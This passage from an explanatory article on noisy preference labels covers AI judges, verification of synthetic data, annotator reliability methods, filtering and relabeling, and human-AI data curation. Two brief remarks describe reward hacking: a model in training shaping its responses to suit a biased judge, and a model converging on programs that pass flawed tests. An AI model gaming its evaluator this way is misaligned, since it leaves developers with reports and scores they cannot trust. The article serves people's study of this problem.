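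Using several models as judges doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

All these biases matter more in training than in evaluation. A leaderboard biased towards length misjudges the responses it receives, but a model in reinforcement learning can change its responses to suit the judge, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns.

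### AI labels or human labels?

AI labels can still be more accurate than human ones. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges disagreed with experts on 15 to 21% of pairs, no more often than people did in the older figures above. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of the labels and Claude Opus 4.6 with 95.6%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. An annotator with a few minutes per question would struggle to match the best of these models. But when the label records which kind of response a user prefers, there is no objective answer, and a judge can only predict what people would choose.

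The way a developer asks a model for labels also matters. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that a model's labels agreed with people's more often when it scored each response separately than when it chose between two.

An AI judge's agreement with people measures the quality of its labels only indirectly, because labels matter for their effect on the trained model. To compare human and AI labels directly, researchers could have people and an AI judge label the same pairs, then train the same model separately on each set of labels. People should evaluate the resulting models, because an AI judge may favour the one trained on its own labels. Lambert reports that human and AI labels come out roughly equal in academic studies, but this could still hide large differences between tasks.

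Developers can also split the labeling between models and people. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes an early Anthropic system that trained its reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. This makes sense if written principles can define one quality well and the other depends more on what each user wants.

### Checks from outside the model

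Whether synthetic data improves a model depends largely on whether the checker makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the data. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. A checker that misjudges 10% of answers, independently of the writer, keeps 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 2.7%. If the checker shares many of the writer's errors and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, it still keeps 720 right answers but also 120 wrong ones, and the error rate falls only to 14.3%. If the writer checks its own work and accepts every answer, the error rate stays at 20%.

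An expert, a database or a program that runs code can provide an independent check. A second language model is only partly independent, since it shares some of the first model's mistakes. Self-Instruct had no independent check on its answers. Its filter only compared new instructions with those already in the pool and applied a few format rules, so it could not catch the outputs that the audit found unacceptable, which were about two in five.

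Experiments support using outside checks. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) labeled UltraFeedback responses using a reward model combined with correctness checks. Models trained with DPO on these labels consistently did better than those trained on the original GPT-4 labels. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites two studies in which verified synthetic examples did much better than unverified ones and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. This is stronger support for synthetic data than the Self-Instruct result, because the human examples in that comparison covered different tasks from the test.

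Developers can combine checking with accumulation. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a strong, verified labeller answers each new batch of synthetic prompts. The developer adds the batch to all earlier data and retrains from the same base model every time, so a bad round doesn't affect the next model's starting weights.

A verifier's errors then limit how good the model can become. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that after many rounds a model converges on whatever its verifier accepts. For example, if the unit tests for a sorting program never include an empty list, a model can train on thousands of verified programs that all crash on empty lists. If rewards range up to C and the verifier's judgements differ from the truth by a KL divergence of ε, the model's true reward can fall short of the verifier's estimate by at most C√(2ε).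 With C at 1 and ε at 0.02, the shortfall can be up to 0.2.

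## Which repairs to the data work, and what do they cost?

The simplest repair is to have several people label each pair and take the majority vote. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right on 78.4% of pairs, because all three are right on 34.3% (0.7³) and exactly two are right on 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). But the extra labels cost money that could have paid for labels on new pairs.

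### More labels or more pairs?

The number of labels needed to overcome random flips grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so a noisy label is worth about (1 − 2ε)² of a perfect one. In this example, a single label has a flip rate of 0.3 and is worth 0.16 of a perfect label. The majority vote of three labels has a flip rate of 0.216 and is worth 0.32, about twice as much for three times the labelling cost.

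Whether that is worth the money depends on how much each pair costs to make. The table compares the two plans for a budget that would pay for 12,000 labels.

| Cost of making a pair, in labels | Pairs with one label | Worth, in perfect labels | Pairs with three labels | Worth, in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 1,920 | 4,000 | 1,290 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 960 | 3,000 | 968 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 480 | 2,000 | 645 |
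| 9 | 1,200 | 192 | 1,000 | 323 |

The plans break even when making a pair costs 0.97 times as much as one label. If annotators err only 16% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT, a single label is already fairly reliable, so the break-even cost rises to about 2.3 times that of a label. Making a pair costs almost nothing if a model writes two responses to a prompt the developer already has, but much more if an expert has to write the prompt.

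A developer can get the same majority label with fewer annotations by asking the third annotator only when the first two disagree. At 70% accuracy this happens on 42% of pairs, so the average pair needs 2.42 labels and the break-even cost falls to 0.4. If all three annotators label every pair, the dataset should record how they split, because a unanimous vote is right 93% of the time and a 2–1 vote only 70%, the same as a single annotator.

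Kappa gives the worth of a label directly. For two annotators with equal and independent error rates, and labels split evenly between A and B,

κ = 2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2ε)²

The kappa of 0.45 for InstructGPT's annotators therefore means that each of their labels was worth a little under half a perfect one.

Neither plan removes a bias that the annotators share. In the earlier case, each annotator is wrong on 60% of pairs that compare a short correct answer with a long one containing a subtle mistake. A majority vote of three annotators is wrong on 64.8% of those pairs, so voting makes the labels worse.

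### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing the true answers. The paper is about medical records, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently.

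A simple case shows why this is possible. Let s be an annotator's accuracy, doubled, minus 1, so that s is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If Ana and Ben make independent mistakes, and err equally often in both directions, then

2 × agreement − 1 = s(Ana) × s(Ben)

With a third annotator, Cal, there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives s(Ana)² = 0.64, so s(Ana) is 0.8 and Ana is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal.

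The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean that all three people are usually wrong. Their votes fit both solutions equally well, so the developer has to assume that most annotators do better than chance. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method fails if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers.

Dawid and Skene's full method allows any number of annotators and labels, and a different error rate for each true label. It uses the repeated estimation described earlier instead of solving equations. In Passonneau and Carpenter's worked example, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators choose category 1 for an item, and a third, more accurate annotator chooses category 2. The calculation gives category 2 a probability of 89%, even though the majority chose category 1.

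Much of that certainty comes from category 2 being more common. In preference data, where the better response is equally likely to be A or B, the same three votes would give the minority's choice a probability of only 66%.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to labels for the meanings of words in sentences. They collected up to 25 crowd labels for each item, at less than half the cost of the usual approach with trained annotators. Most of the estimated labels had high certainty, even for words on which the trained annotators had often disagreed. But that certainty depends on the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently, so it doesn't establish that the labels were right.

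The assumption fails badly when annotators share a bias. Suppose Ana and Ben always choose the longer response, which is the better one in half the pairs, while Cal reads carefully and is right on 90% of pairs. Ana and Ben agree on every pair, and each agrees with Cal on half of them. The equations then give an accuracy of 100% for Ana and Ben and 50% for Cal.

### Filtering out suspect labels

Collecting repeated labels to measure people's preferences on individual pairs soon becomes too expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that it takes 97 labels to measure people's preference on an evenly matched pair to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Filters avoid this cost by using a trained model to find the labels most likely to be wrong.

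*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method for data labelled by category. The developer first obtains a prediction for every example from a model that did not train on that example, because a model that had memorised a wrong label would repeat it. The developer then sets each category's threshold to the average probability that the model gives that category across the examples with that label.

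Suppose annotators marked prompts as safe or unsafe, and the thresholds are 0.9 for safe and 0.6 for unsafe. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.65 for a prompt marked safe, the label is a probable error because 0.65 is above the threshold for unsafe. A prompt marked unsafe is not flagged if the model gives "safe" the same probability, which is below 0.9. Separate thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about one category than another. The developer counts the probable errors of each kind, removes them, and retrains with weights that make up for the examples lost from each category.

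On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method estimated that 645 images of missiles had the broader label "projectile", and cleaning the data moderately improved the accuracy of image classifiers. The method's guarantees assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true category, which is plausible for missiles and projectiles. In preference data, the only categories are "A is better" and "B is better", and which response is called A is arbitrary. The assumption therefore means that labels are flipped at random, which excludes errors that depend on the responses' length.

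The flagged examples may also differ from those people would pick out. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the label errors people recognised and those confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a set of small images.

#### Keeping the clearest preferences

Another kind of filter keeps only pairs in which one response seems much better than the other. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues described earlier, requiring a gold reward gap of at least 1.39 helped against errors on close pairs, but requiring a gap of at least 4.6 removed too much data.

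Lin and colleagues tested a version that needs no gold reward. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's public dataset, measured the gap between its rewards for the two responses in each pair, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the widest gaps. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the final language model's response to the chosen response in the test data.

| Language model and training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
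|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and reported the best result, which favours the subsets over the full data. The filter beat random subsets by 6 to 11 points, and this comparison is fairer because both had the same advantage.

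But the filter may not have worked by removing wrong labels. It uses the size of the gap and ignores its direction, so it keeps pairs in which the reward model strongly contradicts the label. A pair like the one that marks "That's a tough one" as the better advice on studying would be among the first kept. The new reward models also ranked test pairs about as accurately as those trained on random subsets, though with wider gaps. In RLHF, wider reward gaps act much like a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a developer might get part of the same gain by adjusting the penalty and keeping all the data.

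#### Hard cases and minority views

Filters can discard good labels along with bad ones. Suppose 1,000 people each compare a long response with an equally accurate short one. Of these, 900 prefer long responses, 100 prefer short ones, and everyone misclicks 10% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels will score long responses higher. A filter that removes every label the model contradicts will leave only labels that favour long responses. Of the 180 labels it removes, 90 are misclicks and 90 accurately record the minority's preference.

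Hard pairs are at risk for a similar reason. A reward model that has learned to rely on length will score the longer response higher even when the label correctly favors the shorter one, and those pairs are the most important ones for training it.

Lin and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Performance fell when they kept less than about half of the data, and they attribute the drop to the reward model learning a simplified preference. They did not check which pairs were lost. Shen and colleagues tested a filter that selected pairs with dissimilar responses. The filter often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters, but for models with at least a billion, the selected pairs worked about as well as a random sample of the same size. Larger models may already be able to learn from subtle differences, so there would be less reason to discard pairs with similar responses.

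Reversing a suspect label keeps the pair but does more damage than discarding it would if the label was right. In the example with 1,000 people, reversal would turn 90 accurate votes for the short response into false votes for the long one. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested reversal on Anthropic's dataset, using the average vote of ten reward models to choose which labels to reverse. On 100 harmful prompts, the resulting language model won 66 comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 10. On 100 ordinary requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20. They suggest that the labels for harmful prompts were noisier. People may also agree more about what is harmful than about what makes an answer helpful.

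### Collecting better labels

Careful collection can prevent errors that no filter would find. The best comparison of methods is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models by the company Skywork AI. The same annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. Liu and colleagues then added each set to the same starting data and measured the reward model's average score on a group of benchmarks.

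| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Notes and a guideline for each pair as well | 72.1 |
| The full checking procedure and outside tools as well | 74.2 |

A language model wrote the notes, which described the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good response needed. Together with the guideline, they worked like a rubric (a list of criteria) for judging that particular pair. Under the full procedure, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but they made the final decision themselves.

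Before any checking, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from ordinary annotation is within that range, and the further gain from notes and guidelines is barely outside it. The gain from the full procedure is much larger. This is good evidence for giving annotators the means to check an answer, although it comes from a company testing its own data and doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the stricter instructions.

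Guidelines can also become too rigid, as in the television study that Kraus and Kroll describe. Splitting a vague question may work better than adding rules. When Safe RLHF's workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, their agreement (kappa) was about 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety, compared with 0.23 for a single overall preference. Two separate judgements take more time, but together they were more useful than two overall preferences would have been.

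#### Ties, strength and reasons

If the form offers no tie option, an annotator who can't tell two responses apart has to guess. The guess carries no information about which response is better, and a tie option keeps it out of the training data. Slight preferences do carry some information. In the three-day repeat test mentioned earlier, people with a slight preference made the same choice again 58.6% of the time. By the formula for kappa, such a label is worth about 0.17 of one that people would always repeat. It deserves a small weight, but a developer can assign that weight only if the form asks how strong the preference is. The test was small, and it measured whether people repeated their choices, not whether they were right.

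HelpSteer3-Preference also required annotators to write reasons, but most of its high agreement came from filtering, so that agreement is poor evidence that writing reasons improved the labels. The main support for this practice is therefore the judgement of the developers who chose it.

#### Repeated items and experts

Showing annotators a few pairs twice helps identify those who click at random. If someone repeats their choice on 80% of 20 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish this person from a random clicker, who would repeat about half their choices, but not to rank careful annotators. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 repeated pairs per person. The test also can't catch someone who always chooses the longer response, because that person would repeat every choice.

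Experts can be worth much higher pay. An annotator who errs 5% of the time produces labels worth 0.81 each, about five times as much as those from someone who errs 30% of the time. A developer could therefore pay the expert about five times as much per label and break even, or more if the pairs are expensive. But a degree doesn't guarantee that accuracy. The experts in Lv and colleagues' study of research reports had a kappa of 0.43, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors, although they were judging reports of similar quality. Before paying for experts, a developer can test them and cheaper annotators on questions with known answers.

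### Combining people and AI judges

People can't carefully check millions of preference pairs, so Liu and colleagues used human labels to guide AI judges. They began with 40 million pairs from public datasets and worked in two stages.

In the first stage, people labelled a small "gold" set with the full procedure, and AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set. A reward model was trained on the silver set and tested on the gold set. For each gold pair it got wrong, a search retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data for the AI judges to label. For gold pairs it got right with low confidence, the search retrieved fewer. The AI judges were always given similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

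The second stage used no new human labels. If the reward model's output matched a pair's existing label, the pair could stay. Otherwise, the AI judges decided, again using human-labelled examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, was also used to check whether to keep a label. This left 26 million pairs.

Human labels contributed most of the measured benefit in the first round. Filtering with AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Giving the judges similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than AI judging alone. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for the whole process, partly because human annotation took so long. They also acknowledge that their AI judges may have been too weak. The best judges have improved since then, so the 0.1-point gain may understate what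 AI filtering could do now.

The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, so many of the discarded labels were probably wrong, not just ambiguous.

The new model also depended less on style. In a test where style sometimes favours the worse response, the earlier 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.1% on the easy version and 54.0% on the hard one, while the new model scored 97.0% and 86.5%. Filters based only on a reward model tend to preserve its biases. Careful human checks may have corrected some of those biases here, but the new model also trained on far more data.

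### A small clean dataset or a large noisy one?

If errors are random, 10,000 labels with a 5% flip rate are worth about as much as 51,000 with a 30% flip rate. The larger dataset is the better purchase only if each label costs less than a fifth as much, including the cost of the pair. If the errors follow a feature such as length, more data from the same source will not correct them.

With an early 16-million-pair version of their dataset, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than the one they started with. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the set, was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. But choosing those pairs required the human labels and AI judges described above.

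Shen and colleagues compared existing datasets on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. SafeRLHF gave the best results on safety at every size they tested, and 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. They attribute such differences to how relevant the data is to the task, so this comparison is only weak evidence for the value of clean labels.

In the same study, reward models kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy on test pairs after 30% of the training labels were randomly flipped. These percentages overstate the models' robustness because guessing is right half the time, so a model that fell from 70% accuracy to guessing would still have kept 71% of its accuracy.

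The table below sets these repairs beside three from earlier sections: corrected losses, soft labels and double-turn labels.

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three labels | Independent errors | Accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4% by calculation | 2.4 to 3 labels per pair |
| Dawid and Skene's method | Differences in annotators' reliability | Confident word-meaning labels at under half the usual cost | Several people must label the same items |
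| Confident learning | Confusion between categories | Moderate gains on images | Extra training runs; poor fit for preference pairs |
| Keeping clear preferences | Close pairs with unreliable labels | 6 to 11 points better than random subsets | About half the data, including some hard cases |
| Reversing suspect labels | Wrong labels | Large gain on harmful prompts, none on requests for help | Several reward models; can reverse minority views |
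| Guidelines and checking tools | Unclear tasks and missed mistakes | 3.2-point gain in one company's test | Annotators' time |
| Ties and strength of preference | Forced guesses | One small repeat test | Fewer firm labels |
| Written reasons | Careless choices | Mainly developers' judgement | Writing and review time |
| Repeated items | Random clicking | Calculation | Extra labels; misses consistent bias |
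| Expert annotators | Lack of knowledge | Calculation; agreement not always higher | Higher pay |
| Joint human and AI curation | Errors in very large datasets | Strong benchmark results from the company that built it | Careful human labels and millions of AI judgements |
| Corrected losses | Random flips | Mixed results; no protection against bias | An estimate of the flip rate |
| Soft labels | Legitimate disagreement | Preserve the split in votes | Many labels per pair |
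| Double-turn labels | Judging a question before its answer | 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous questions | Simulating users' replies |
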